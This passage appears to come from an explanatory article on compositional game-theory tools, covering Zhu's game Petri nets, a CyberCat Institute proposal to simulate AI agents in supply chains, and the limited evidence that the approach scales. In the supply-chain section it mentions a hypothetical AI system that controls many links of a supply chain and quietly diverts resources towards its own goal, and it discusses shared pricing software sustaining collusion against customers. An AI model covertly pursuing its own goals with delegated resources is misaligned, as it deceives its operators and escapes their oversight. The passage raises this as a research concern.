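Game Petri nets, which Zhu proposed in October 2026, instead join games through tokens, which can stand for resources, permits or completed tasks. A game's outcome produces tokens, and a later game starts only when the tokens it needs are available. For example, if two repair jobs share one inspector, the job that takes the inspector's token makes the other wait. One outcome can also start several games, and a game may have to wait for several others to finish.

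Zhu says that open games have strategic players and exact rules of composition, but no built-in notion of resources, of games that wait for one another, or of which situations a system can reach. A net can be used to prove facts about which situations are reachable that hold whatever the players choose. For example, a rule that no repair may start without a permit makes an unauthorised repair impossible, while a fine only makes it less attractive. In Zhu's model of a computer intrusion, decoys, like a fine, reduce the attacker's expected gain but don't make the target unreachable.

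This criticism is partly about convenience. The irrigation model tracks a shared resource by passing the remaining water from one farmer to the next, which works because the farmers always take water in the same order. Systems in which the order depends on who finishes first are harder to represent, and delayed messages caused this difficulty in the staking model. Zhu's own method for solving games one by one also assumes that only one is active at a time. He regards the two approaches as complementary, since an open game could describe the flow of information inside a single game of the net.

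### AI in supply chains

*AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (CyberCat Institute, 2023) proposes using the engine to study AI systems that make economic decisions. It argues that advanced AI undermines the individuality of agents, because decisions that look independent may have a common source. For example, competing firms might buy pricing software from the same supplier, or ask the same language model what to order and what to charge.

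In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on whether the players decide separately or one program decides for both. Suppose two sellers can keep prices high (cooperate) or undercut each other (defect). If they decide separately, both undercut. If a single program makes one choice and applies it to both, each seller gets 2 from high prices or 1 from undercutting, so a program that maximises either seller's payoff keeps prices high. The sellers gain, but their customers pay more.

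The pricing study supports part of the argument. Programs trained separately usually stopped colluding when matched against each other, while a shared restriction on their design could preserve collusion. But the study used simple learners in a small market, and the Institute's researchers said in 2023 that almost nothing was known about how language models would behave in this role.

They planned to build simulated economies and replace the players' usual decision procedures with Q-learners or language models. They also described a hypothetical case in which one AI system controls many links of a supply chain and quietly diverts resources towards its own goal. They hoped the simulations would provide evidence for debates about regulation.

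No results from these simulations appear to have been published. The CyberCat Institute has one later post in its supply-chain category, *Value Chain Integrity*, from April 2024, and a December 2025 index of its posts lists none that report the planned experiments. The claim about individuality is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with indirect support from pricing programs, but it has not been tested on the advanced systems that prompted it.

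### Has anyone shown that the method scales?

The boldest claims come from people with an interest in the software. In the 2023 proposal, the CyberCat Institute says that its models are "2 orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to build", but gives no measurements. It also says that they are not inherently more accurate than other models. In its 2025 article for pricing experts, however, it claims that the approach represents real markets far more accurately than standard economic models. Philipp Zahn, who helped develop both the theory and the engine, gives an address at the company 20squares in the published article by Bolt and colleagues.

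Frey and colleagues, who include Hedges and Zahn, are more cautious. They call the method a "representational advance" and say that it offers no new equilibria and no faster way to find known ones. Their irrigation sessions support this description, because the variants share components and are easy to compare.

Independent evidence is scarce. Jansma's study is the clearest example of someone outside the core group using the engine to design a new game, though he thanks Hedges and Zahn for their comments and received some funding from the Ethereum Foundation. His main theorem has a short proof that readers can check without the software. In *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols*, Rain (2025) reports that analysing games piece by piece scales better, but he used a separate tool called CheckMate, so his result supports composition in general more than open games.

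The published examples are small. The irrigation sessions have at most four farmers and a monitor, the staking episode has one proposer and two validators, the pricing study has two firms, and the cake-cutting code has three players. They show that modellers can reuse and replace components, but none includes a comparison of build time or run time with the same model in another tool. The airline pilot project may have been much larger, but without published figures nobody outside the project can tell whether it delivered the promised advantage.
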